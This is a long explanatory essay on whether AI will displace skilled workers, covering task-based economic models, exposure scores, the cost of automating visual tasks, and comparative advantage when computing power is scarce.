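# Will AI cost skilled workers their jobs in the long run? The arguments from cost and complementarity, and the replies from task-based models

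## The question, and how economists divide jobs into tasks

Economists have argued about machines and employment since the Industrial Revolution, mostly about workers such as weavers, dockers, telephone operators and clerks. Artificial intelligence has extended the argument to skilled workers, meaning people whose pay reflects training or experience that is slow to acquire, such as lawyers, programmers, radiologists and electricians. If AI can do most of what these workers do, will fewer of them have work in the long run, once firms have adopted the technology and workers have moved between jobs?

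Earlier forecasts of mass unemployment have a poor record. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes predicted that technology would keep raising incomes through the century but leave large numbers of people without work. He was right only about incomes. In 1983, another economist, Wassily Leontief, compared workers to horses, which lost their economic role when engines arrived. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, recall both predictions and take Leontief's comparison seriously. They ask what advantage people have that horses lacked, and when it would no longer be enough to keep people employed.

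### Four outcomes that people confuse

Asking whether AI will lead to job losses raises several separate questions. The economist Bharat Chandar points out in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that even "net job losses" could refer to labour force participation, hours worked or earnings. The four outcomes to distinguish here are employment in an occupation, total employment, wages, and the labour share, which is the fraction of national income paid for work.

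Suppose an economy has 100 workers, ten of them translators, and everyone earns £50,000 a year. Wages total £5 million out of a national income of £7.5 million, so the labour share is 67%. After translation software arrives, six translators move to jobs in other occupations, the average wage rises to £55,000, and national income rises to £10 million. Employment in translation has fallen by 60%, total employment has not changed, the average wage has risen by 10%, and the labour share has fallen to 55%. Whether AI has destroyed jobs in this economy depends on whether we count jobs in translation or jobs overall.

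### Who gets each task

Economists traditionally model an economy with a single formula relating output to capital and labour. In the best-known version, the Cobb–Douglas production function, labour's share of income is constant by construction, as del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) note in *AI and jobs*. That function is therefore poorly suited to studying whether technology could shrink labour's share. Task-based models instead divide production into many tasks. A task is a unit of work, such as checking a contract, that a person or a machine can perform, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Each task goes to labour or machines according to cost.

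*Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998) put this idea into a model of growth. Machines in the model save labour but use up capital, so firms adopt them only in countries with high productivity. A machine that costs £40 a day is worth buying if it replaces a worker earning £100, but not if it replaces one earning £20. *Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018) discussed two further implications of the model. Demand for labour rises in the tasks that people keep, because those people work alongside more capital. But labour's share of income falls towards zero, which did not fit the historical record.

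Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, argued that computers could take over "routine" tasks, the ones that a programmer can write down as explicit rules. Computers replaced people in that work and made them more productive in nonroutine work, such as solving new problems or persuading others. This explained much of the rise in demand for graduates between 1970 and 1998. Machines have since learned to do some of the tasks they gave as examples of nonroutine work, including driving through city traffic, reading the handwriting on a cheque and forming a persuasive argument.

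Acemoglu and Restrepo turned the assignment of tasks into a general rule. Line up all tasks in order, from those where people have the least advantage over machines to those where they have the most. Let W be the hourly wage, R the cost of having a machine do one unit of any task, and γ(i) the number of units of task i that a person completes in an hour. A unit of task i then costs W/γ(i) if a person does it and R if a machine does. The two costs are equal at the task J for which

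γ(J) = W/R.

Technology sets a separate limit, I, the last task that machines can do at all. Machines do every task up to I or J, whichever comes first.

With a wage of £60 an hour and a machine cost of £20 per unit, the break-even point is three units an hour. A lawyer who can check two standard contracts an hour costs £30 per contract, so the machine checks the contracts. The same lawyer can make five short calls an hour to anxious clients, at £12 each, and keeps the calls even if the machine could make them equally well. A new machine that can do another task has no effect on wages or employment if the lawyer does that task more cheaply, because nobody buys the machine. But if the machine cost, R, falls to £10, the break-even point rises to six units an hour and the lawyer loses the calls too, because keeping them depended on the wage relative to the cost of the machine.

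### Substitutes, complements and σ

Economists call inputs substitutes when one can replace the other, and complements when more of one raises the value of the other. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give the examples of self-checkout tills, which replace cashiers, and an autopilot, which makes the pilot's remaining work more valuable. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%.

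Suppose making dinner takes chopping and cooking, and a new food processor halves the cost of chopping. If σ is 0.5, the kitchen uses about 41% more chopping relative to cooking, but at half the price, so spending on chopping falls by 29% relative to spending on cooking. A larger share of spending then goes to the cook. If σ is 2, the kitchen switches to dishes that need more chopping, such as salads. Chopping quadruples relative to cooking, and relative spending on it doubles. If σ is exactly 1, the division of spending doesn't change. The two tasks are complements, in the sense used here, when σ is below 1.

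A machine can be a perfect substitute for a person within one task and still be a complement to the same person across tasks. Autor and colleagues' production function has exactly this shape:

Q = (routine labour + computers)^(1−β) × (nonroutine labour)^β

Here β is a number between 0 and 1. The formula adds computing to routine labour, so the pay for a unit of routine work can't exceed the price of the computing that would replace it. It multiplies that sum by nonroutine labour, so cheaper computing makes nonroutine workers more productive. A bookkeeper who also advises clients does both kinds of work.

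### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

When machines take over tasks that people did, demand for labour falls (the displacement effect). Automation also lowers costs and expands output, which raises demand for labour in the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). Which effect is larger depends mainly on how much money the machines save.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's wage formula becomes simple if σ is 1, people are equally good at every task, and the amounts of capital and labour do not change. Write a for the share of tasks that machines already do. Automating a further small slice of tasks, da, changes the wage by

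dW/W = [ln(W/R) − 1/(1−a)] × da.

The logarithm is the productivity effect. The more a person costs relative to a machine, the more everyone gains from switching to the machine. The fraction is the displacement effect, which grows as workers crowd into fewer tasks. When machines do a tenth of all tasks, further automation raises wages only if a person costs more than about three times as much as the machine, and this threshold rises to about seven times when machines do half. So mediocre technologies may be the ones to worry about. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, uses the term "so-so" for machines that are just cheap enough to replace people and save little by doing it.

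Over a longer period the amount of capital does change, and this helps workers. Automation raises the return on capital, so people invest more until the return falls back to its old level, and the extra machines make the remaining human tasks more productive. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's long-run model, the whole productivity gain then goes to wages. Wages rise but the labour share still falls, as in the economy with the translators. This result assumes a single kind of worker, but for a radiologist, what happens to their own skill group matters more than the average. Restrepo's review makes clear that, with several skill groups, a group that loses its tasks can end up with lower real wages if its members can't move into other tasks and the cost savings are modest.

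The labour share need not keep falling, because new tasks also appear. When people do these tasks better than machines, demand for labour rises, which is called the reinstatement effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2007 came from the faster growth of occupations with new job titles. They also answer Leontief's comparison of workers to horses by arguing that people, unlike horses, have had a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks. Automation can also slow further automation, because it makes labour cheaper, which weakens the incentive to automate and strengthens the incentive to create new tasks for people. But if capital becomes cheap enough relative to wages, machines eventually do every task in the same model.

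Nakamura and Zeira reach a more optimistic conclusion. In their model, new tasks arrive so fast that unemployment caused by automation shrinks towards zero. The result depends partly on the assumption that the labour share never falls to zero, which they acknowledge is an assumption about the future. That assumption is close to what people worried about AI dispute.

### What an exposure score measures

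Public debate relies more on exposure scores than on these models. Exposure measures how much of a job AI could technically do, whether or not using it would pay. The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Human raters and the AI model GPT-4 judged each task in the US government's catalogue of occupational tasks. They assessed whether a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), or software built on one, would at least halve the time the task takes without loss of quality. About 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. Better-paid jobs tended to score higher.

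Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish between helping a worker and replacing one, so their measure of exposure can't by itself predict job losses. Suppose a law firm's lawyers spend half their time on exposed tasks, and AI halves the time those tasks take. The same work now takes three-quarters of the time. The firm needs a quarter fewer lawyers if clients want no more legal work than before, but the same number if lower fees bring in a third more work.

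The scores are also dated and somewhat fragile. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which three newer models applied the 2023 rubric to the same occupations. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 depending on which model did the scoring. The models disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that mix thinking with physical work, a group that seems to include many electricians.

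Actual use lags behind too. In a March 2026 study, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared the scores with records of what people used Claude for. They found that AI could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while Claude covered 33%. For computer programmers alone, coverage was 75%. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.64 between the 2023 scores and observed use across 756 occupations, so the scores account for roughly two-fifths of the variation in use.

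Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, though hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 into exposed occupations may have slowed. They also note that a prominent earlier study classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, yet most of those jobs were still growing healthily a decade later. Exposure scores can suggest which occupations to examine for job losses, but they don't show that losses will happen. They do carry some information about risk. Lund and colleagues cite work in which a combination of five measures explained about 30% of the differences in unemployment risk between occupations.

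### Why more work does not guarantee good wages

People who doubt that AI will cause lasting unemployment often point to the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does is lost to people. *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that savings from automation return to the economy as higher wages, higher profits or lower prices, and that people spend them on other things, which creates new work. *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, an essay from the venture capital firm a16z, similarly argues that the amount of work has no fixed limit because human wants have none.

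They are right that the amount of work isn't fixed, but the assignment rule applies to new work as much as to old. Suppose a machine can provide a new service for £20, and a person can provide it three times an hour. No employer will pay that person more than £60 an hour. If the machine's cost falls to £2, with prices elsewhere unchanged, the ceiling falls to £6. There would be as much work as anyone could want at that wage, but many people would turn it down. The ceiling applies to every task except those that machines can't do, or can't do in sufficient quantity. ITIF expects plenty of those tasks to remain, and lists police officers, plumbers, priests and flight attendants among the people who do them. ITIF may be right, but the list from 2003 is a reason to doubt that such a list will stay accurate for long.

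### The arguments in brief

According to the cost argument, automating a task is economically viable only if it costs less than paying people to do it. For many tasks, building, running and checking an AI system may cost more than the wages it would save. The argument can hold even for AI that outperforms people at everything. Such AI still needs computing resources (compute), and using compute for one task has an opportunity cost, which is the value of its best alternative use. If compute is scarce, its owners will use it for the most valuable work and leave other tasks to people.

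According to the complementarity argument, AI raises the value of the human work it does not replace. The tasks in a skilled job depend on one another, so when AI makes most of them cheap, the remaining tasks limit how much gets done, and employers pay more for them. Cheaper services also attract more customers, and new kinds of work appear.

Economists who reply with task-based models accept both mechanisms and ask what happens to them as automation nears completion. The limiting case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which these economists define as AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough compute. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, concludes that people may keep some of the work in such an economy, at wages that converge to the opportunity cost of the compute needed to replace them. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), Restrepo adds that if compute and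 human skill are the only scarce resources, average wages are higher than before AGI, while labour's relative role shrinks. In other task-based models, wages rise as long as some essential tasks still need people, and collapse when the last of those tasks is automated.

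## When a machine can do the task but a person is cheaper

The assignment rule above gives the machine a set price for each unit of a task, but many AI systems have no such price. A firm first has to build a system or adapt an existing one, so the cost per task depends on how many tasks the system then does. The cost argument is therefore strongest for small firms and for tasks that take up little of anyone's day.

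Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, give the example of a small bakery considering computer vision, AI that interprets images. Its five bakers earn $48,000 a year each and spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of ingredients. A camera and a trained model could do the checking, but this would save only about $14,000 a year in wages, and a vision system costs far more than that.

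### What the system costs

Svanberg and colleagues compare two sums over a system's expected life of five years. One is the pay for the working time that the task takes up. The other is the cost of the system:

C = E + D + T + Σ [ (M + K·D′) / 1.05^t + (U + K·T′) / (1.05 × 1.22)^t ], summed over t = 0 to 4.

E is the cost of the engineering work to build the system, D the cost of collecting and labelling example images, and T the cost of the computing to train a model on them. Each year the firm pays M for maintenance and U for running the system. It retrains the model K times a year, at a cost of D′ for fresh images and T′ for computing. The 1.05 discounts future costs by 5% a year, and the 1.22 reflects an expectation that computing will keep getting cheaper.

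The cost of engineering is the obstacle for the bakery. Svanberg and colleagues took their figures from an IBM project that cost $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain, or about $2.9 million over five years after discounting. The bakery would save about $65,000 over the same period. Running the system costs almost nothing by comparison. In 2023, an hour of cloud computing cost $0.34 and was enough to classify about 50 million images. Even if the computer ran for as long as the bakers would have spent looking, it would cost about $48 a year per baker.

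Spreading the engineering over more bakers lowers the average cost. The minimum viable scale is the size of deployment at which the average cost of using the system equals the cost of the labour it replaces. With these figures, a firm needs about 220 bakers to cover the engineering alone, which an industrial bakery might have. Svanberg and colleagues also describe a "bare-bones" version, with free data, free computing and a team of two engineers, that costs about $720,000 over five years and would still need 55 bakers to break even.

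### How much visual work was worth automating in 2024

To see how common the bakery's problem is, the researchers went through nearly 20,000 task descriptions in the US government's occupational catalogue. They picked out 420 tasks that computer vision could do, such as checking medical images or inspecting products for defects. They asked people who knew the jobs for the highest error rate at which a worker would still count as qualified. Each task got nine answers on average. They also drew on 35 of their own case studies and compared the cost of people and machines across US businesses of every size.

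Visual tasks accounted for 1.6% of pay in these businesses, and only 23% of that pay went to tasks worth automating. About 36% of jobs included at least one visual task that a machine could do, but only 8% included one that the employer could profitably automate. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work.

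These figures describe costs in early 2024, and the engineering estimate behind them is shaky because it comes from a single project, which forecast time series and didn't involve images. But the result is less sensitive to this estimate than one might expect. Varying the cost assumptions one at a time, including cutting engineering costs to a fifth, never raised the 23% above 33%, although the bare-bones version raised it to 49%.

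The share moves so slowly because the value of a task varies enormously between firms. Some tasks are not worth automating even with a $1,000 system, while others would justify one costing more than $100 million. Each time costs halve, only some of the remaining tasks become worth automating. According to the study, costs have to fall exponentially for the share of automated work to rise linearly.

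High pay makes a skilled task more attractive to automate, and so does having many people in one firm who do little else. Fixed costs best protect low-paid work scattered across small firms, which is not the work of most lawyers or radiologists. But difficulty often protects skilled work, because a system that must make fine distinctions with few errors costs more to build.

### The last points of accuracy

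Svanberg and colleagues gave each firm only two options, a system as accurate as a qualified person or no system. Several of the same researchers have since dropped that restriction. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let the firm choose any level of accuracy, a, and leave the rest of the work to people. The firm then pays

[1 − δ·r(a)] × (labour cost without AI) + κ(a),

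where δ is the part of the task that depends on sight, r(a) is the share of that part that AI takes over, and κ(a) is the cost of a system with accuracy a.

To work out r, Li and colleagues measure how much uncertainty the AI removes. Suppose a zoologist has to decide which of 500 equally likely species is in a photograph, and the AI narrows the list to ten. Uncertainty, measured by the logarithm of the number of options, falls from 6.2 to 2.3. If the job requires a definite answer, the AI has done about 63% of the work. In general,

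r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_required),

where the three H's are the uncertainty at the start, after the AI has finished, and at the level of error that people normally reach.

The formula assumes that a person's working time is proportional to the remaining uncertainty. This assumption rests mainly on laboratory studies of reaction and reading times, so the formula may overstate the time saved in professional work. For example, a radiologist who receives a shortlist of diagnoses may still have to examine the whole scan.

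The cost, κ, is convex in accuracy, so each further point costs more than the one before. In the formula Svanberg and colleagues used, halving the error rate takes about 320 times as many labelled images. Li and colleagues trained an image model under 80 combinations of task difficulty, data, model size and training time, and also found diminishing returns. On a simple yes-or-no task, a small system could replace 80% of the labour, and a system with four times the images, five times the training steps and a model 20 times the size could replace 91%.

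Suppose a manufacturer expects to spend $6 million over five years on workers who visually inspect parts for defects. Li and colleagues estimate that engineering a system costs about $3.5 million and that images cost about $6 each, including regular replacement. The small system uses 25,000 images. If its computing costs $20,000, the firm spends about $3.7 million in total and saves $4.8 million in labour, so it buys the system.

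The larger system would save another $640,000, but the extra images cost about $460,000, and training takes 100 times the computing, which adds almost $2 million. So the firm keeps the small system and pays people to do the remaining fifth of the work. There may be a cheaper way to reach 91%, but the firm faces the same choice at every step, and it stops when the next improvement costs more than the labour it saves.

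On harder tasks, investment keeps producing gains for longer. When the task was to choose among 500 categories, the same upgrade raised the share of labour the model could replace from 35% to 75%.

Li and colleagues applied the model to the 420 visual tasks, using a survey of 3,778 people who said they were familiar with the occupations. They estimate that AI would do 10.8% of the exposed work, measured by pay, if each firm built its own systems. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because so many firms are small.

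The 11% and the 23% were calculated differently, so the lower figure is not evidence that computer vision became less economical between 2024 and 2026. Svanberg and colleagues count all the pay for a task if a sufficiently accurate system would cost less than the people doing it. Li and colleagues count only the labour that the firm actually saves, so a task that AI half automates adds half its pay to the total. They also exclude the parts of each task that don't depend on sight, and they require systems to match a typical worker rather than the worst acceptable one, and to be retrained six times a year instead of once.

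Li and colleagues call partial automation "often the economically rational long-run outcome" and not just a stage on the way to full automation. They reason that going from good to near-perfect accuracy will remain much more expensive than reaching good accuracy, even as prices fall.

That seems right about the shape of the costs, but it doesn't establish the conclusion. The firm needs only the accuracy of a person, not perfection, and in their model that target is fixed. If every cost halves, the level of accuracy worth paying for moves closer to the target. After enough halvings it reaches the target, and no part of the task is left for the person.

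### Sharing one system among many firms

Adding users has much the same effect as cutting costs. Suppose 50 manufacturers like the one above make similar enough parts to share a single inspection system. Together they would spend $300 million on labour. The upgrade that would have saved one firm $640,000 now saves the group about $32 million, for roughly the same extra $2.4 million in images and training. The group should buy the upgrade and probably improve the system further.

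Both studies estimate that this effect is very large. If one supplier could provide each system to the whole US economy, Svanberg and colleagues estimate that 88% of pay for visual tasks would be worth automating, up from 23%. Li and colleagues estimate 99.6%, up from 10.8%. Full automation accounts for 95.8 percentage points of their total, which leaves very little partial automation. Even if firms share systems only within narrowly defined industries, their total is 96.7%.

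| How firms obtain the system | Svanberg and colleagues: share of pay for visual tasks worth automating | Li and colleagues: share of visual work automated, by pay |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own | 23% | 10.8% (2.4% through full automation) |
| One supplier serves the whole economy | 88% | 99.6% (95.8% through full automation) |

The most serious difficulty for the cost argument, as presented in these studies, is that the fixed costs of automation protect a worker only as long as each employer has to pay them separately. The software industry exists largely to spread those costs across many customers.

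Some work looks safer even when firms within an industry share AI systems. Under that assumption, Li and colleagues compare airport security screeners with zoologists. Screeners spend about 24% of their time on visual tasks, most of which involve few categories, and AI takes over nearly all of that time. Zoologists spend 13% of their time on visual tasks with more than 250 categories each, and AI takes over less than half of that, all through partial automation. But highly trained workers don't always fare so well. Orthodontists are among the most affected workers in the study, at 16% of their working time.

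Svanberg and colleagues doubt that shared AI services will spread quickly. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not be able to find cancer in ultrasound images, even though the occupational catalogue lists both as one task. Firms may refuse to share the images a supplier needs to train its system. Selling to thousands of separate businesses is also slow and expensive. In the team's simulations, shared services lead to much automation within a decade if their scale grows by 20% a year, but take decades to reach their potential if their scale grows by 5% a year.

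These are good reasons to expect a delay, but weaker reasons to expect people to keep the work permanently, because each successful supplier removes the obstacle for its whole market. A lack of competition would not necessarily save the jobs either. *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by members of the same research team for Brookings, a Washington think tank, warns that shared AI services could become natural monopolies. A monopolist can charge just under the cost of the labour it replaces. Firms would still buy, so workers would lose the task, but customers would see little of the saving.

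### Do general-purpose models remove the cost?

Brookings uses "last mile" to mean fitting a general AI system to a particular business. Both cost studies already assume that a firm starts with a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that others can adapt, and the expense they describe is that of adapting it. If a model can do the task without adaptation, most of that expense goes away, and the minimum viable scale may fall to a single user.

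Svanberg and colleagues thought it unlikely that general models would work for every task without adaptation. In one of their case studies, a manufacturer's staff had to identify broken parts from photographs sent in by customers. No general model would have been trained on enough pictures of that firm's parts to identify them. The researchers expected language to be different, because language models transfer more easily between settings and firms already hold a lot of useful text. They left open how many language tasks would need no adaptation.

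Later evidence suggests that the number is considerable. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 cases of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, deployed in organisations. In 14 of them, the developers used an off-the-shelf model with written instructions and no further training. The sample contains only projects that reached deployment, so it is weak evidence of how many others failed for lack of customisation. But it does show that a firm can often skip the data collection and retraining that raise κ. Using such a model can also be very cheap. *Artificial Effort* (2026) reports 82.5% accuracy on tasks from economic experiments for less than $0.25 each.

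Images were harder, at least until recently. *Roboflow100-VL* (2025) tested models on 100 specialised image collections. Most methods that used few or no examples from a collection struggled to reach 10% on a standard measure of how well a model finds and labels objects. Models trained further on the images did better. This supports the case for customising vision models as of May 2025, but general models have improved a great deal since.

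General models also change who pays for the last few percentage points of accuracy. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to evaluate AI output on more than 6,000 text tasks from real occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most text tasks by 2030.

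The gains were spread across many kinds of work, and the developers of the models paid for them. A law firm that uses such a model gets the next improvement without paying for its own training project. But Mertens and colleagues count a task as a success if the result is minimally sufficient. A lawyer whose clients expect nearly flawless contracts will have to check the output for longer than these percentages suggest.

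The rest of the last mile is the work around the model, such as installing cameras, connecting the system to company records and reorganising jobs. Much of this work is skilled, and for now it creates jobs as well as adding to costs. AI could do some of it too. Engineers' pay makes up nearly all of the $1.8 million in the IBM project, and people already use AI for much of what programmers do.

### Delay or permanence

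Svanberg and colleagues simulated what happens if each firm keeps building its own systems and the total cost of those systems falls by a constant percentage every year. Half of visual work, measured by pay, becomes worth automating by 2026 if the cost falls 50% a year, but the share is still below half in 2042 if the cost falls 10% a year.

The bakery's system has to become about 44 times cheaper to break even. That takes about five and a half years if costs halve annually, 17 years if they fall by 20% a year, and 36 years if they fall by 10%. In all three cases the bakers eventually lose the task, but they may not lose any jobs, since 6% of five bakers' time is only 30% of one baker's time.

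The relevant rate is how fast the whole system gets cheaper, and some parts get cheaper much faster than others. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a reply to Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, cites estimates that better algorithms for language models were worth a 22,000-fold increase in computing between 2014 and 2023, and that more efficient hardware was worth a further 45-fold increase. Together these imply that the computing cost of a given level of performance fell by more than three-quarters a year.

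Engineering and data costs don't fall as quickly as computing costs. Suppose a system costs $1 million in computing and $1 million in people's time, and the computing cost falls by 50% a year while the cost of people's time falls by 5%. After five years, the computing costs $31,000 and the people still cost $774,000. The total has fallen by only 60%, and even free computing would now make little difference. Brookings makes the same point about bottlenecks, arguing that the pace of automation comes to depend on whichever cost falls most slowly.

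Thompson and colleagues conclude from the 2024 simulations that employing people will remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year. This is true only of the tasks that take longest to become worth automating, since in the same scenario half the work is worth automating within a few years.

Halving a cost every year for twenty years reduces it about a million-fold, so $2.9 million of engineering would cost less than $3. If people are still cheaper for those last tasks by then, the estimated cost of automating them must have been extremely high to begin with, presumably because the tasks demand very high accuracy. But Svanberg and colleagues had no data on systems above 95% accuracy. They had to extrapolate for the roughly 40% of tasks that need more, and they acknowledge that the estimates are sensitive to the method.

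Such extrapolations call for some caution, because a steep cost curve shows what further progress would cost with a given method, and researchers keep changing their methods. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) projected that reaching a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, would take at least 100,000 times more computing. The projection assumed that methods would keep improving at their past pace, and the paper itself called for new ones.

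A delay can still matter a great deal to the people affected. US private employers eliminated about 11% of jobs a year between 2017 and 2019 and created slightly more than they eliminated. In the 50% scenario, automation removes at its peak 6% to 8% of visual work a year, measured by pay. Svanberg and colleagues conclude that displacement will be gradual enough for retraining and other policies to help. But AI would replace much more than visual work, and its effects may add to the usual job losses. As AI becomes cheaper than radiologists for more of their tasks, retirement can absorb much of the change if it takes 25 years, but not if it takes five.

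The cost argument shows that people keep a task permanently only if some part of the machine's cost stays above the cost of the labour it saves. Fixed costs can stay that high for rare or highly local tasks, if adapting a system to each site always takes expensive human effort. They are unlikely to stay that high for work needed in similar form by thousands of firms, who can share them, and this includes much of what lawyers, programmers and radiologists do. A more general argument that people will keep tasks permanently needs a cost that doesn't shrink when spread across many firms, and the main candidate is compute, if it stays scarce.

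Both cost studies also take wages as given. If pay falls along with the machine's price, as it does under the wage ceiling described earlier, the worker keeps the task but loses income.

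## Comparative advantage when computing power is scarce

Thousands of firms can share the cost of building an AI system, but they can't all use the same computing capacity at once. If compute stays scarce, its opportunity cost may therefore leave people doing work that AI would do better.

The idea of comparative advantage goes back to David Ricardo, who argued in 1817 that a country can gain from importing goods it could make more efficiently itself, because this frees its workers to make goods in which their advantage is greater. The economist Daniel Susskind points out in *What will remain for people to do* that task-based models have the same mathematical structure as modern versions of Ricardo's theory, with people and machines in place of two countries and tasks in place of goods.

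Susskind asks us to imagine that the footballer Lionel Messi is also the world's fastest knitter. Messi would then have an absolute advantage in both activities, because he does both better than anyone else. He should still buy his jumpers, since every hour of knitting would cost him an hour of a footballer's income. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than others would, and Messi's comparative advantage is in football.

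### Smith's argument and its conditions

The best-known application of comparative advantage to AI is *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), by the economics blogger Noah Smith. He accepts that AI may one day do every task better than people, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs, many of them similar to today's.

On his blog, Noahpinion, Smith gives the example of an AI that could work as a doctor or an electrical engineer. With a certain amount of compute, the AI produces $1,000 of value in an hour-long medical appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. The same compute would produce $2,000 of value in engineering, so using the AI as a doctor gains $1,000 but gives up $2,000. If the AI does the engineering and the human doctor sees the patient, together they produce $2,200.

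The argument needs a limit that applies to AI but not to people. Compute is such a limit because people can work without it, whereas both people and AI need energy. Smith therefore describes high pay as possible, not guaranteed. If limits specific to compute keep it scarce, wages can rise as society gets richer. He suggests that in a country with an income of $10 million a head, rich people would readily pay $2,000 to see a doctor. But if making more compute takes only more energy, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until other people can't afford food. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he complained that many readers had missed this condition, and he called for laws to limit how much land and energy data centres use.

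### What a lawyer could earn

Suppose one unit of compute can either earn $1,000 a day designing chips or write ten legal memos a day. Each AI memo then costs $100 in lost chip-design earnings. A lawyer who writes one equally good memo a day can therefore earn up to $100 a day, even though the AI writes ten in the same time.

More generally, let v be the value of a unit of compute in its best other use, c the amount of compute AI needs for the task, and h the number of times a day that a person can do it. The most that a person can earn in a day is

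v × c × h.

The lawyer's work is worth as much as the compute it frees, which here is $1,000 × 0.1 × 1, or $100. Comparative advantage depends only on c × h, the amount of compute freed, so a person should do whichever task frees the most. Pay also depends on v, the value of each unit of compute.

Now suppose that chipmakers produce so many more chips that a unit of compute earns only $20. That unit can still write ten memos, so a memo costs $2, and the lawyer can earn at most $2 a day. The lawyer still has a comparative advantage in writing memos, and it is still efficient for the AI to design chips instead, but the lawyer's wage has collapsed. In Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, wages also converge to the cost of the compute that could do the same work.

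Better software has a different effect from more chips. If a new model does twice as much of both kinds of work with the same compute, and the price of chip design doesn't change, a unit of compute earns $2,000 or writes 20 memos, so a memo still costs $100. If the model improves only at law and writes 100 memos, the ceiling on what a lawyer can charge for a memo falls to $10. AI that improves only at law therefore threatens a lawyer more than AI that improves at everything, at least until the extra chip design lowers the price of that work.

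Two dollars a day might also buy more than it does now. The lawyer's pay still buys a tenth of a unit of compute a day. If everything else the lawyer buys gets cheaper as fast as compute does, the lawyer is no worse off. But food, housing and heating take land and energy as well as compute, and land and energy may not get cheaper.

### Compute can multiply and people can't

Many technologists told Smith that he was underestimating how cheap compute would become. He replied that comparative advantage would still matter however abundant compute became. The more AI produces, the richer society gets and the more it will pay for AI's best uses, so the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else keeps rising.

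The argument from comparative advantage is convincing about who does which task, but less convincing about pay, which depends on the value of the last unit of compute. Suppose chip design has enough demand to use 1,000 units at $1,000 each, and any further unit can earn only $20. The 1,001st unit makes the economy slightly richer, but it also makes memos available at $2 each. For the lawyer's pay not to fall, new uses worth $1,000 per unit have to appear as fast as new chips do. They might, but comparative advantage gives no reason to expect it.

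Chipmakers have an incentive to keep expanding as long as a unit of compute earns more than it costs to make and run. In the long run, the opportunity cost of compute should therefore fall towards the cost of producing more of it, unless something stops the expansion. The supply of people responds to demand far more slowly. One reader, commenting on Maxwell Tabarrok's *What about the horses* (2025), estimates that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, while a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes.

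Noah Smith thinks compute might remain scarce. He cites Rock's law, which says that the cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years, as a sign that turning energy into compute will remain difficult. But a more expensive factory can also make far more powerful chips, so the law does not show that compute is becoming more expensive. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an email exchange from March 2024, Steve Newman objected that the world could keep building new factories anyway, or build more of the previous generation. Smith agreed, and said he didn't know whether investment would eventually remove the limit on compute, because that depends on the technology.

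Cheap compute on its own lowers pay but not employment. As long as compute has any value, there is some wage at which a lawyer is worth hiring, though the lawyer might not accept it.

### What happened to the horses

Leontief (1983) compared workers to horses in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*. Horses had a comparative advantage too, and *Learning (more) from horse employment history* illustrates why it didn't keep them in work. Suppose that in a day a horse can plough one acre or do five ton-miles of haulage (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough five acres or do 50 ton-miles. Each acre ploughed means five fewer ton-miles of haulage if a horse does it and ten fewer if a tractor does, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

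A farmer with three acres to plough each day can give one to the horse, which frees the tractor to haul another ten ton-miles. If haulage pays 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse brings in $1 a day. But if the horse costs $1.50 a day to keep, the farmer is better off without it. The calculation is the same as for the lawyer, with the cost of upkeep added.

By 1960 the US horse population had fallen 85% from its peak. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but cheaper feed was not enough to prevent the decline.

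Earlier machines had often increased demand for horses. After the railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester, daily coaches on the route fell from 29 to one in about three years. But horses were needed to carry goods and passengers to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The long record of technology creating new work for people is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because horses had a similar record until a machine arrived that could replace them at nearly everything.

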